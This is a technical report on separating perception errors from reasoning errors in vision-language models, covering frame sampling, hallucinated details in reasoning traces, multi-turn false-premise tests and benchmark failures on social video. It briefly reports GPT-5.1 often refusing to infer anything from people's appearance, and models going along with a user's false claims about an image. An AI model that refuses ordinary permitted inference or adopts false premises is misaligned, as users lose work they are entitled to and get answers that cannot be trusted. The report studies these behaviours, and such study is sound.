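# Telling perception errors from reasoning errors in vision-language models

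## What separates a perception error from a reasoning error

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. When its answer is wrong, the model may have misread the image or video, which is a perception error, or it may have read it correctly but drawn the wrong inference, which is a reasoning error. The final answer often looks much the same either way, so an evaluator needs to define both errors clearly and then use separate tests to tell them apart.

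In an invented ten-second clip, a woman in an office lifts a heavy box onto a shelf. She winces for half a second, squeezing her eyes shut and pulling her lips back from her teeth. A colleague beside her reaches towards her shoulder. An evaluator asks why he reaches out, and the right answer is that she has hurt herself and he wants to help.

Suppose one model answers that the man is congratulating the woman because she is smiling, but no one smiles in the clip. A second model accurately describes her shut eyes and drawn-back lips, then concludes that she is furious with him and that he is trying to calm her down. A third answers that he is reaching for the box. The video software gave this model only one frame per second, and the wince fell between two frames. Those frames show a calm woman holding a box and a man stretching out his arm, so a person who saw only them might well give the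 same answer. A grader with an answer key would mark all three answers wrong without learning why the models gave them.

### From pixels to an answer

The third answer makes sense only if one knows how the system processes a video before the model writes anything. Encoding every frame takes too much computation, so most systems encode only a sample, as *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) explains in its outline of the usual design. According to Google's developer documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default and may lose detail in fast action at that rate. If a system samples a frame every Δ seconds, the chance that a frame falls within an event lasting d seconds is d/Δ, when d is shorter than Δ. At one frame per second, the half-second wince therefore has a 50% chance of being missed.

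The problem is worse for long recordings, because many systems also cap the number of frames. The model in *Penguin-VL* (2026) switches to a fixed number of evenly spaced frames once a video exceeds its limit. If the cap were 300 frames, for example, an hour of footage would be sampled every twelve seconds, and the wince would have one chance in 24 of appearing in a frame. Later stages can't make up for a missed event because, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) puts it, "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame."

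Each sampled frame goes to an image encoder, a neural network that divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting component then converts these lists, often after some compression, into visual tokens, which take up places in the language model's input much as words do. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so if a face in a group shot is 100 pixels wide, the area from the eyebrows to the chin gets three or four tokens. The division is less strict in practice because encoders mix information between patches. Other models compress less at this step. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a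 component that merges two-by-two blocks of patches, while Gemma 3 averages four-by-four blocks.

The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, expresses this as a product of probabilities. With V for the visual tokens, Q for the question and y₁ to y_L for the successive tokens of the answer:

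$$p(Y \mid V, Q) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, Q, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

A vision-language model generates each new token from the picture, the question and everything it has already written. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. A trace might open with "her eyes are shut" and end with "so she is in pain", and the same network produces both statements by the same operation. Nothing in that operation marks where seeing stops and inferring starts. The boundary between the encoder and the language model doesn't mark it either, because the language model still has to recognize her wince from the visual tokens. Evaluators who divide a single model into a perception stage and a reasoning stage are therefore imposing that division from outside.

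Some systems do have a visible boundary between perception and reasoning. In a two-model pipeline, a vision-language model describes the image or video, and a separate language model, which never receives the visual input, answers from the description. ("Pipeline" on its own will mean the whole path from pixels to conclusion, whether it runs through one model or two.) *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025) compares one-model and two-model arrangements on the task of naming a speaker's emotion in a short clip from a television show. In the first arrangement, the vision-language model named the emotion itself. In the second, InternVL2 26B described the speaker's face and body language, and GPT-4o-mini chose the emotion from text alone. Because only text passes between the two models, an evaluator can read what the second one had to work with. If the description mentions a smile that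 never happened, the error started with the first model.

Splitting the pipeline in two makes the intermediate text readable, but it doesn't guarantee that the text contains only perception. Chakraborty and colleagues prompted for descriptions at different levels of interpretation, from a woman having raised eyebrows and pursed lips at the lowest level to her being furious at the highest. A describing model that writes "furious" has already made the inference, and the model downstream has no picture to check it against. However, the lowest level performed poorly, perhaps because a list of facial movements omits much of what a viewer takes in, so the team left it out of a later experiment.

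### The classes of error

Chakraborty and colleagues define a visual cue as something directly observable in a video, such as a smile. Happiness is not a visual cue because it has to be inferred. A social inference is a conclusion about people that goes beyond what is visible, such as an emotion, an intention or a relationship.

| Class | Definition | In the invented clip | Where the repair lies |
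|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | The model gives a wrong account of what is observable: it invents, misses or misreads a cue | It reports a smile | A better image encoder, more visual tokens, training against invented cues |
| Reasoning error | The model draws a wrong conclusion from cues it read correctly | It reports the wince and concludes that she is angry | A stronger language model, training on social inference |
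| Mixed error | The model misreads a cue, and its conclusion stays wrong after someone corrects the misreading | It reports a smile; with a correct account of the wince, it concludes that she is angry | Both of the above |
| Input loss | The decisive frame or detail never reaches the model, because of frame sampling or reduced resolution | The wince falls between two frames | Denser sampling, higher resolution, a closer crop |

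Hallucination here means only the perception error in which a model reports a cue that is not there. Researchers also use the word for many other things, including false statements in plain text. A model that mistook the wince for a yawn would be misreading a cue, and one that described the box and the shelf but detected nothing in the woman's face would be missing a cue.

The last column of the table shows why the distinction matters in practice. Retraining the language model on social situations won't fix a model that invents smiles, nor will a better encoder fix one that mistakes pain for anger. There is some evidence that improving perception can help. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that write out their reasoning, cites experiments by Ghosal and colleagues in which models did significantly better on visual reasoning tasks when they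 had more accurate and better structured perceptual information. That finding is about particular models and tasks, so it doesn't justify assuming that the next failure will also be a perception error.

Mixed errors are hard to diagnose because repairing only one stage doesn't change the score. In the table's third row, fixing the encoder changes the answer from "he is congratulating her" to "he is calming her down", which is also wrong. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the encoder had been working correctly.

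Input loss deserves its own class because the model did nothing wrong with what it received, and because it is often the easiest failure to fix, sometimes by changing one setting. Chakraborty and colleagues took 30 frames from clips of under four seconds. That is more than seven frames a second, enough for a half-second wince to appear in at least three of them, so skipped frames can hardly explain many of their models' mistakes. If they had tested the same models at one frame per second, skipped frames could have explained any of the mistakes.

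Detail can be lost at several points, so the classification also needs a rule for resolution. Google's documentation describes a setting that reduces the number of visual tokens for each video frame from 258 to 66. If a cue disappears at the low setting and returns at the high one, the failure counts as input loss caused by the setting. If the cue is still missing at the model's best setting, but a person can make it out in the frame as delivered, the failure is a perception error.

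Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe a newer way of handling video in which the model chooses which parts to inspect and at what speed, and can go back over a stretch at a higher frame rate. They report accuracy gains of up to 7% on standard video benchmarks, and they list split-second changes among the things that one frame per second easily misses. With this method, the model does some reasoning before it looks. If it never fetches the seconds around the wince, the failure is still input loss by the definition above, but the cause is a poor decision about where to look, and a higher default frame rate may not fix it.

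### Where seeing ends and inferring begins

The definitions so far depend on the word "observable", but people disagree about what it covers, most sharply when it comes to faces. People say "she looks sad" of a photograph as readily as they say "she has dark hair", but it is unclear whether they see the sadness or infer it.

*Cognitive penetrability and emotion recognition in human facial expressions* presents an argument from adaptation, which it credits to the philosopher Ned Block, that we see emotions in faces. After long exposure to a face that expresses one emotion, a viewer becomes less likely to recognise that emotion in a similar face shown afterwards. Percepts, unlike concepts, adapt in this way, so the recognition seems to be part of perception. But the article also argues that this perceptual process is sensitive to the viewer's background knowledge. If that is right, calling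 it perception no longer separates it cleanly from what the viewer believes.

Experiments on faces in context make the two kinds of error even harder to separate. Aviezer and colleagues paired faces that people took for disgusted with bodies posed in anger or sadness. Observers often gave the face the body's emotion, even though they had been told to attend to the face. In a related experiment, people could not tell from the face alone whether a tennis player had just won or lost a point. When they could also see the body, they rated the same face as positive or negative to match it. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (Steward, Mewton and colleagues, 2025) reviews both experiments and pools results on emotion labelling from 30 articles. On average, adding a mismatched cue, such as a cowering body with a happy face, lowered the share of observers who chose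 the intended label by 29 percentage points, while a matching cue raised it by about 13. Steward and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated these effects. They prefer "agreement" to "accuracy" because the studies compare observers' answers with a label assigned in advance, not with what the person in the picture felt.

Barrett and Kensinger (2010) tested whether people remember the background behind a face better when they have to name the face's emotion. Students looked at faces against neutral backgrounds, such as a lake or a patio, and either named the emotion or judged whether they would approach or back away. In a later memory test, the students who had named emotions recognised 67% of the backgrounds that had appeared behind fearful or disgusted faces, while the other students recognised 44%. The study was small, with about nine students in each condition, and it did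 not test whether context changes how people read a face. Still, the result fits the idea that viewers turn to the surroundings when they have to name an emotion, as one would expect if the face alone were not enough to identify it.

The judgement "she looks sad" combines several visible cues with an interpretation of what they add up to. If an evaluator scores it as perception, a model that read every cue correctly but weighed them differently from the annotators will be charged with a perception error. Some evaluators therefore add a middle class for things that a scene implies without showing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a class called "latent inference" for this, which also includes missed cues. A middle class acknowledges the difficulty, but it gives graders two boundaries to disagree about instead of one.

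As a rough rule, in the rest of this report we count anything a careful viewer could point to in the frame as perception, and anything beyond that as reasoning. If a video shows a man extending his arm and a woman wincing, a viewer can point to the outstretched arm, the shut eyes and the drawn-back lips. Movement also counts as perception, though the viewer may need to point to two frames, one with the arm at the man's side and the next with it extended. Recognizing sadness in a face counts as reasoning, because a viewer asked to point to the sadness could only point to features like the mouth or the tears. "Wince" usually implies pain, but we use it only to describe what the face does, so concluding that the woman is hurt is still an inference.

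This rule is a convention, and it doesn't settle whether anyone literally sees sadness. If Block is right, the rule counts some cases of seeing as reasoning. The rule is useful because two people looking at the same frame can check each other's verdicts.

The rule also makes it harder to establish that a model read an image correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a man who smiles with tears in his eyes and a slumped posture while his partner comforts him. InternVL2 26B identified the smile and took it as evidence of joy, which the researchers class as misinterpreting a correctly identified cue. They may be right, but a viewer can also point to the tears. If the model missed them, the mistake began as a perception error, even though the model identified the smile correctly.

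## How a misread image becomes a wrong conclusion

A misreading leads to a wrong conclusion only if it changes what the model writes afterwards. A model that overlooks a smiling man's tears, for example, may still notice his slumped posture and correctly conclude that he is sad. A misreading can affect the later text in at least four ways, depending on whether the later steps have access to the picture and how much the model uses it. The evidence on these is uneven. Much of it comes from models with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), which is small by the standards of 2026, and most of these models are variants of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

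### When the reasoner has only a description

In a two-model pipeline, the reasoning model receives a question Q and a description D, but never the picture V. Its answer A therefore depends on the picture only through the description:

$$p(A \mid V, D, Q) = p(A \mid D, Q)$$

Whenever this holds, a standard result called the data-processing inequality follows:

$$I(V; A \mid Q) \le I(V; D \mid Q)$$

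Here *I* stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The answer can't reveal more about the picture than the description did. A better reasoning model can still only guess at what the description left out, though its guesses can be better.

Omissions and inventions in a description cause different errors. Suppose the description of the clip with the heavy box reads "a woman lifts a box onto a shelf and a man reaches towards her". The wince is missing, so the reasoning model has to rely on a language prior, which is what it expects from text alone, and someone who reaches towards a person lifting a box usually wants to help with the box. If the description adds that the woman is smiling, the reasoning model starts from a specific false fact, and careful reasoning won't help because "he is congratulating her" is a sensible conclusion from that text.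 A contradiction in the description might show that something was wrong, but not which part. Some designs let the reasoning model send questions back to the describing model, which can recover an omitted cue but may not correct an invented one, because the same model that misread the face answers the questions.

This mechanism follows from the design of the pipeline, but only experiments can show how often it causes errors. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on single models. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, tested basic visual skills such as counting shapes and recognising letters. In one variation, they asked models to redraw a picture as SVG, a code that describes shapes and their positions, before answering questions about it. This generally didn't help and often made the answers notably worse, and the code contained errors in shapes and orientations. The commercial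 models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) date from 2024, so current models may well write more accurate code.

### Invented details as premises

A single model still has the picture available when it answers. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, split its output into a reasoning trace c and a final answer a, and write the probability of the two together as a product:

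$$p(c, a \mid V, Q) = p(c \mid V, Q)\; p(a \mid V, Q, c)$$

The picture V appears in both factors, so a model that has written "she is smiling" in its trace could still use the picture to answer that she is hurt. But the second factor also includes the trace, so the invented smile is part of the context for the answer, just as the question is, and nothing marks it as less reliable than the picture.

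In February 2026, Fang, Li and colleagues tested how often such inventions reappear in the answer in *Seeing Through the Chain*. They used R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, two small models that write traces, and scored the trace and the answer separately with CHAIR, which compares the objects a text mentions with those people have labelled in the photograph. When the trace mentioned an object that wasn't there, most answers did too, a higher rate than for the base model, Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't write a trace. When the trace had no invented objects, the answer almost always had none either.

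Kong and colleagues, whose team shares several members with Fang's, found the same pattern. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*. Working mainly with R1-Onevision, they found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in traces and in answers.

Fang and colleagues call their comparison a causal analysis, but sorting outputs in this way can't establish causation by itself. A model given a dim photograph of a crowded kitchen table might mention a fork that isn't there in both its trace and its answer. The trace may have caused the error in the answer, or the model may have mentioned the fork anyway because it was working from the same ambiguous visual tokens both times. The comparison with the base model doesn't settle this, since the base model's rate is an average over all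 the photographs, while the outputs with hallucinated traces probably come disproportionately from the difficult ones.

CHAIR tests ask the model to describe a picture, so its final answer largely repeats the description already in its trace. Close agreement between the two is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence of whether a model that sees a smile that isn't there would go on to conclude that someone is being congratulated.

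To find out whether the trace matters, researchers have to change it. Fang and colleagues did this indirectly. They used a larger model to correct the invented details in the traces, then trained the smaller models to prefer the corrected versions. For one of these models, Orsta-R1, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 40.7% to 35.3%. The share was 37.3% without the part of the training that dealt with traces alone, and 39.7% without the part that covered trace and answer together. The test used 300 photographs, so the two-point difference from the trace-only part amounts to six descriptions. That is weak evidence, and the training may also have improved the model's perception directly.

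Kong and colleagues came closer to the right comparison. They kept the picture, the question and the correct answer fixed and varied only the trace:

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid V, Q, c_{\text{good}})}{p(a \mid V, Q, c_{\text{bad}})}$$

They made the bad trace by deleting the 20% of its tokens that drew most heavily on the image. Both sides of the ratio use the same image, so the image's difficulty can't explain the difference. The team used a version of this ratio as a training target. For ThinkLite-VL, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 30.7% to 18.7%, while an earlier method that trained on whole responses left it at 30.3%. But the new method also selected better traces for training, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the ratio.

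Hallucinated details in a reasoning trace don't always reach the answer. Kong and colleagues found more hallucination in traces than in answers, so at least some responses had a hallucination in the trace but none in the answer. Hallucinations can also first appear later in a trace. Ma and colleagues divided traces into segments that stayed close to the picture and segments that speculated or made associations. GPT-5 proposed the labels, and three graduate students checked them. The speculative segments had about five times the hallucination rate of the segments that stayed close to the picture.

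This complicates the usual account, in which a misreading comes first and an inference follows. A trace about the clip might correctly list an office, a box and a colleague, then discuss what colleagues usually celebrate, and only then mention a smile. By the definitions used here, the smile is still a perception error, because it is a cue that isn't in the clip. But the model introduced it while reasoning, so a better image encoder might not prevent it.

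### Longer reasoning and less use of the picture

When a model generates a token, it assigns weights to the tokens before it and combines their information accordingly. These attention weights add up to one, so more weight on some tokens means less on others. If a model spread its attention evenly over 256 visual tokens and a question of 44 tokens, the image would get 85% of the attention at the start and 28% after a trace of 600 tokens. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but the example shows that a falling share needn't mean that the model has stopped using the image. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, less than 4% of the attention went to the image while the model wrote its answer.

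Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, looked at whether this decline comes with more perception errors. They compared eight models trained to write traces against their Qwen2.5-VL base models, at sizes of three and seven billion parameters. All eight did worse than their base models on five perception benchmarks. They also gave less attention to visual tokens, and longer traces reduced that attention further.

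The team then varied the length of the traces directly by limiting the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue, or shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with long traces. Accuracy generally rose with length at first and then fell. Models did worse with an empty trace than with one of normal length, even on perception tasks, so some reasoning helped them read the picture. The best length was greater for mathematical questions than for questions designed to provoke hallucinations. The larger models were also more stable as traces grew, so the decline may not be as steep in models many times their size.

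Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested perception partway through a reasoning trace. They had GPT-5 write short true and false statements about each image, such as where a labelled point lies in a triangle. They showed GPT-5 the image but not the question, so that the trace would be unlikely to reveal which statements were true. They then cut a trace off at various points, inserted a statement and asked the model to judge it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did fairly well early in the trace, but its score fell as the trace progressed and ended near 0.5, the score expected from guessing on a balanced set of true and false statements.

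The model's score fell to near chance, which is striking for such simple questions. Some of the decline may come from the unusual format, because each yes-or-no question suddenly interrupts a long calculation. After Tian and colleagues trained the model with these statements, its score stayed around 0.9 throughout, but the training had also given it practice with the format.

In a separate experiment, the team tested whether declining attention to the image caused the errors by showing the image again at four points in the trace. Attention to the image rose sharply, and average accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Because the model and the question stayed the same, this is better evidence that long traces hurt perception than a declining attention curve is, but the effect is small. Reasoning still helped overall in their experiments, although on two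 benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy fell more than two points from its peak before the trace ended.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason not to treat attention as the cause. Rewarding a model during training just for giving more attention to the image barely changed its average accuracy on six benchmarks, from 51.6% to 51.8%. Rewarding it for judging the statements correctly brought accuracy to 56.0%. A model can evidently attend to the visual tokens without getting the right information from them.

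It isn't clear how far these results apply to frontier models. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking, though apparently on worlds presented in text, not images. With thinking, errors about what the context contained fell from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. Errors about causes and effects rose from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The suggested explanation is that a model can settle what is there by rereading carefully, but has room to invent intermediate steps when asked what would happen next. If the same were true of images, longer thinking would make these models misread less often but draw wrong inferences more often, which is almost the reverse of the pattern in the small models.

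### False statements earlier in a conversation

Both the user and the model can make false statements in a conversation. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 4,992 six-turn conversations about photographs and tested eleven models on 2,000 of them. In an invented example, the photograph shows a cat on a sofa but no dog.

In the first turn, the user asks which animal is on the sofa, and in the second, about a detail such as the colour of a cushion. In the third, the user asks "Why is the dog barking?" when there is no dog, and the model should point this out. In the fourth, the user refers to the dog only as "it", and in the fifth, asks the model to draw a conclusion from a supposed feature of the dog. In the sixth, the user asks the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades correlated at above 0.85 with those of three human experts.

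The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each turn for six of the models Jiang and colleagues tested.

| Model | 1: basic fact | 2: detail | 3: false premise | 4: "it" | 5: inference | 6: look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 33.30 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
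| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60 | 37.80 | 69.25 | 63.95 | 62.55 | 78.25 |

In most of these rows, accuracy drops in the second turn and recovers in the third, when many models detect the false premise. It then falls again, often very low, before jumping in the sixth turn. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, does not recover in the third turn because it accepts almost every false premise.

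Qwen3-VL-32B shows the problem most clearly. It answered the third turn correctly in 57% of conversations, but answered the third, fourth and fifth turns all correctly in only 4%. So in more than half of the conversations, it rejected the false premise but then went wrong within the next two turns. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence remains in the model, but the accumulated false text suppresses it. The recovery after "look again" supports this conclusion, since a model that had lost the information couldn't use it one turn later.

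Each turn uses a different kind of question, so the drop in the curve from the first turn to the second may only mean that details are harder than basic facts. Nine of the eleven models also did better in the sixth turn than in the first, when nothing false had yet come up in the conversation. Asking a model to look again hints that something was wrong, and that hint alone could lead it to deny the dog's existence without using the picture. Repeating the last turn with the image removed would show how much of the recovery comes from the wording.

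The team's own repair supports the explanation less than one might expect. It feeds visual information back into the model's middle layers and shifts the answer towards what the model would have said without the conversation. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised fifth-turn accuracy from 3.15% to 3.50%, a gain of seven conversations out of 2,000. The repair may be too weak, but this result hardly shows that restoring visual evidence solves the problem.

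Three of the eleven models lost much less accuracy than the rest between the first and fifth turns. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 lost none, ByteDance's Seed-1.6 lost three points, and GPT-5 lost about 19. Even so, Seed-1.6 got the third, fourth and fifth turns all right in only 42% of conversations, and GPT-5 in 23%. Size alone doesn't prevent the decline, since GLM-4.6V, which has 106 billion parameters, fell from 68% to 10%. An evaluator who reuses this design should decide whether the conversation will contain the model's own earlier answers or scripted false ones, because only the model's own answers can show how its misreadings affect its later conclusions.

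### Misreadings that do no harm

These mechanisms don't always operate, so a model can misread the picture and still get the answer right. Kanade and Ganu collected 150 diagram puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests and had people check the reasoning Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote when solving them. The model solved 41% of the puzzles. Of those roughly 62 correct answers, 29.0% contained a perception error, and only 54.8% had no errors of any kind.

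A model can misread an image and still answer correctly for several reasons. It may have miscounted shapes that had nothing to do with the pattern. Two mistakes may have cancelled out. Most of the puzzles came from a multiple-choice benchmark, so some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. The model might also have chosen the same option whatever it had written about the shapes in its reasoning.

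A model can misread a person's expression and still reach the right conclusion. Suppose a clip shows a hurt woman wincing and a man who wants to help her. A model that mistakes the wince for crying will probably still conclude that she is hurt and that he wants to help, and an evaluator who checks only the conclusion will give it full marks. The same misreading would matter in a clip of someone wincing at a bad joke, because the model might wrongly conclude that the person is hurt.

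Eighteen answers were correct despite a perception error, so finding one in a wrong answer doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Some of the wrong answers with perception errors would probably have been wrong without them.

### The propagation gap

To measure how much a misreading matters, an evaluator can pick one decisive cue for each clip, such as the wince, and record whether the model read it correctly and whether its conclusion was wrong. The propagation gap is the difference between two error rates:

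$$G = P(\text{wrong conclusion} \mid \text{cue misread}) - P(\text{wrong conclusion} \mid \text{cue read correctly})$$

If a model reaches the wrong conclusion in 70% of the clips where it misread the cue and 30% of those where it read the cue correctly, the gap is 40 percentage points. A gap of zero means conclusions were wrong equally often in both groups. Fang and colleagues make the same kind of comparison, but with descriptions in place of conclusions. Most answers were hallucinated after a faulty trace and almost none after a clean one, so their gap must be around 50 points or more.

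However, harder clips inflate the gap. Poor lighting and a half-turned face make it difficult both to see a wince and to work out what is going on between two people. An unusual situation can also make both harder. The model will then misread more cues and draw more wrong conclusions in the same clips, even if its misreadings have no effect on its conclusions.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 easy clips and 100 hard ones. It misreads the cue in 20 of the easy clips and 80 of the hard ones. It reaches the wrong conclusion in 10% of the easy clips and 60% of the hard ones, and within each group this rate is the same whether or not it read the cue correctly.

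| | Easy clips | Hard clips | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue misread | 2 wrong of 20 | 48 wrong of 80 | 50 wrong of 100 |
| Cue read correctly | 8 wrong of 80 | 12 wrong of 20 | 20 wrong of 100 |

The propagation gap is 50% minus 20%, or 30 percentage points. But misreading makes no difference among clips of the same difficulty, and the whole gap arises because most of the misread clips are hard.

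With M for a misread cue, R for a cue read correctly, W for a wrong conclusion and h for the level of difficulty, the gap splits into two parts:

$$G = \sum_h P(h \mid M)\,\big[P(W \mid M, h) - P(W \mid R, h)\big] + \sum_h P(W \mid R, h)\,\big[P(h \mid M) - P(h \mid R)\big]$$

The first sum compares clips of equal difficulty, and the second reflects the different mix of easy and hard clips in the two groups. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30.

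An evaluator could try to remove the second sum by comparing only clips of similar difficulty. That works if the evaluator can measure difficulty well, but a clip that people find easy may be hard for a model, and using the model's own error rate would be circular. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many conclusions would change if the model read the cue correctly.

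An intervention answers that question more directly. The evaluator takes one clip and has the model answer twice, once working from the false cue and once from the correct one. In the notation that statisticians use for interventions, the quantity of interest is

$$P(W \mid do(M)) - P(W \mid do(R))$$

where "do" means that the evaluator sets the cue instead of waiting to see how the model reads it. Every clip now counts on both sides, so the two groups have the same mix of easy and hard clips. In the example, telling the model about the wince would leave its conclusions wrong in 10% of the easy clips and 60% of the hard ones, exactly as before, and the 30-point gap would shrink to zero.

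## Wrong conclusions about people in video

Few published failures come with an intervention like that. Most consist of a clip, a question and a wrong answer, and a reader has to work out how the model reached that answer from what it wrote, which is often one sentence.

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a misread face. (This is Fanqi Kong, not the Kong of *Reasoning Matters*.) The benchmark has 2,792 TikTok and YouTube clips of people interacting, and 5,455 questions with five options each. Asked to describe one person's expression, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose "a mischievous smile" when the right option was "a stoic glare". A viewer can see whether a mouth is smiling, so this is a perception error, although "mischievous" and "stoic" both add some interpretation.

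Gemini was not asked what the person wanted or how he felt about the others in the clip. The example therefore doesn't show whether a model that mistakes a glare for a mischievous smile would also mistake a threat for a joke, though it might well do so. The prompt also told the models not to explain their answers, so Gemini may have chosen the smile only because the other options looked worse.

In other SIV-Bench examples, the social conclusion is wrong, but it isn't clear what the model saw. In one clip, an employee is happy because he has tricked his boss into giving him time off, and Gemini answered that he was scared. It may have misread his face or failed to follow the trick. In another, two friends wear the uniforms of different sports teams, and the model answered that they were teammates. Kong and colleagues attribute this to poor common sense, because different uniforms usually mean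 opponents. But a model that failed to detect the difference between the uniforms would give the same answer, and better common sense wouldn't correct that error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85% of the questions about visible features correctly, but only 54% of those about emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships. This gap doesn't establish that the model sees well but infers badly. Many of the questions about visible features concern things that are easy to see, like clothing, while a judgement about someone's attitude may depend on a raised eyebrow. Some of the questions about visible features also need an inference. In one, the viewer has to work out from scarves and down jackets that the weather is "cold".

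On 200 of the hardest questions, people scored 74.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.5% and GPT-5.1 39.0%. GPT-5.1 often refused to infer anything from people's appearance where the human annotators readily did. These refusals look like failures to draw a conclusion, and a misreading of the video isn't needed to explain them.

### An invented object on a staircase

An older case shows more of the steps between the picture and the conclusion. In *Mementos*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (January 2024) asked models to describe short sequences of images. One sequence shows three men on an outdoor staircase. A man in brown climbs slowly with both hands on the railings, talking to a man in black, while a third man watches from the door.

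GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, described two men play-fighting. In its account, one of them held a long, flexible object, possibly a strip of metal or rubber, and pretended to attack the other with it. It concluded that this was a moment of camaraderie.

The comparison with the human description shows that GPT-4V hallucinated both the object and the fight, but it only suggests that one led to the other. GPT-4V may have mistaken a railing for something in the man's hand, then explained the object as part of a game. Or the wrong conclusion may have led to the invented object, since the description starts by calling the interaction playful and humorous and mentions the object only in the next sentence.

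Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many sequences by checking whether errors about objects correlated with errors about behaviour. For most models the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4. For GPT-4V on everyday scenes, with images given one after another, the correlation was at most 0.19, which means that one kind of error accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the other. The scoring relied on keyword matching, which adds noise, so the true link may be stronger. Some individual cases fit the pattern well. For example, one model mistook a scene for a tennis court, then described a person holding a racket and playing tennis.

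### Humanity's Sixth Sense

The models in these examples are old. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested much newer ones on 288 images and 234 silent videos, with one question about each. The models answered in their own words. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared each answer with a human-written reference answer and a list of required criteria, without seeing the image or video. An answer passed only if it met every criterion.

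Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and 522 passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected any question that a sharp close-up would be enough to answer, because they wanted to test inference rather than perception. They also required unanimous agreement on the right answer.

Twenty people who took the test scored 93.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, and most of the others scored below 40%. Social understanding was the weakest of the four domains for 21 of the 25 models. They averaged 24.4% on it, compared with 34.1% on the other three domains. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% on the social tasks, while people scored 89.1%.

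Part of this gap may come from the use of video rather than from the social content. Three quarters of the social tasks use video, compared with 37% of the rest, and the models did on average 7.3 percentage points worse on video than on images. If that difference applied equally to every domain, it would explain a little under three points of the ten-point gap, leaving about seven unexplained.

Guo and colleagues treat the results on emotions, intentions and beliefs as a measure of agreement with the annotators' judgement, so a "correct" answer may not be true of the people filmed.

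Two of the published failures show how hard it is to find the source of a social mistake. In one, the question is why a man in green isn't crossing a road when nothing blocks his path. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, answered that he was accompanying a parade. According to the reference answer, he has stopped to photograph a marching band and is holding up a phone or camera with both hands. The model's one-sentence answer doesn't mention a phone, which suggests that the model missed it, but the model could have detected the phone and treated it as unimportant.

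Another question is who is paying the least attention in a meeting. GPT-6 Astra chose an older man because he was looking at the camera, while the annotators chose a woman who was looking down. The reference answer doesn't contradict the model about where the man was looking. The model may have overlooked the woman, which would be a perception error, or it may have seen both people and treated looking at the camera as a stronger sign of inattention, which would not.

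### Two mistakes that a closer look corrected

Guo and colleagues also ran four model set-ups as agents that could write and run code to extract frames, enlarge them and look again. Two of these runs come closest to showing every step from a misreading to a wrong social conclusion.

Claude Opus 5 had to judge from a 30-second rugby clip which team probably won. The correct answer is the white team, because several of its players raise their arms after the whistle while the other side stands with slumped shoulders. The model answered wrongly in all three ordinary attempts. It described a kneeling player in white as being in "the classic posture of a beaten player" and concluded that the team in red and black had won.

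The model's own words link the player's posture to its conclusion, but they don't show that it misread the posture, because he may really have been kneeling. It seems to have missed the celebration around him. When run as an agent, the same model enlarged a small area around the players, sampled the first moments at eight frames per second and gave the right answer.

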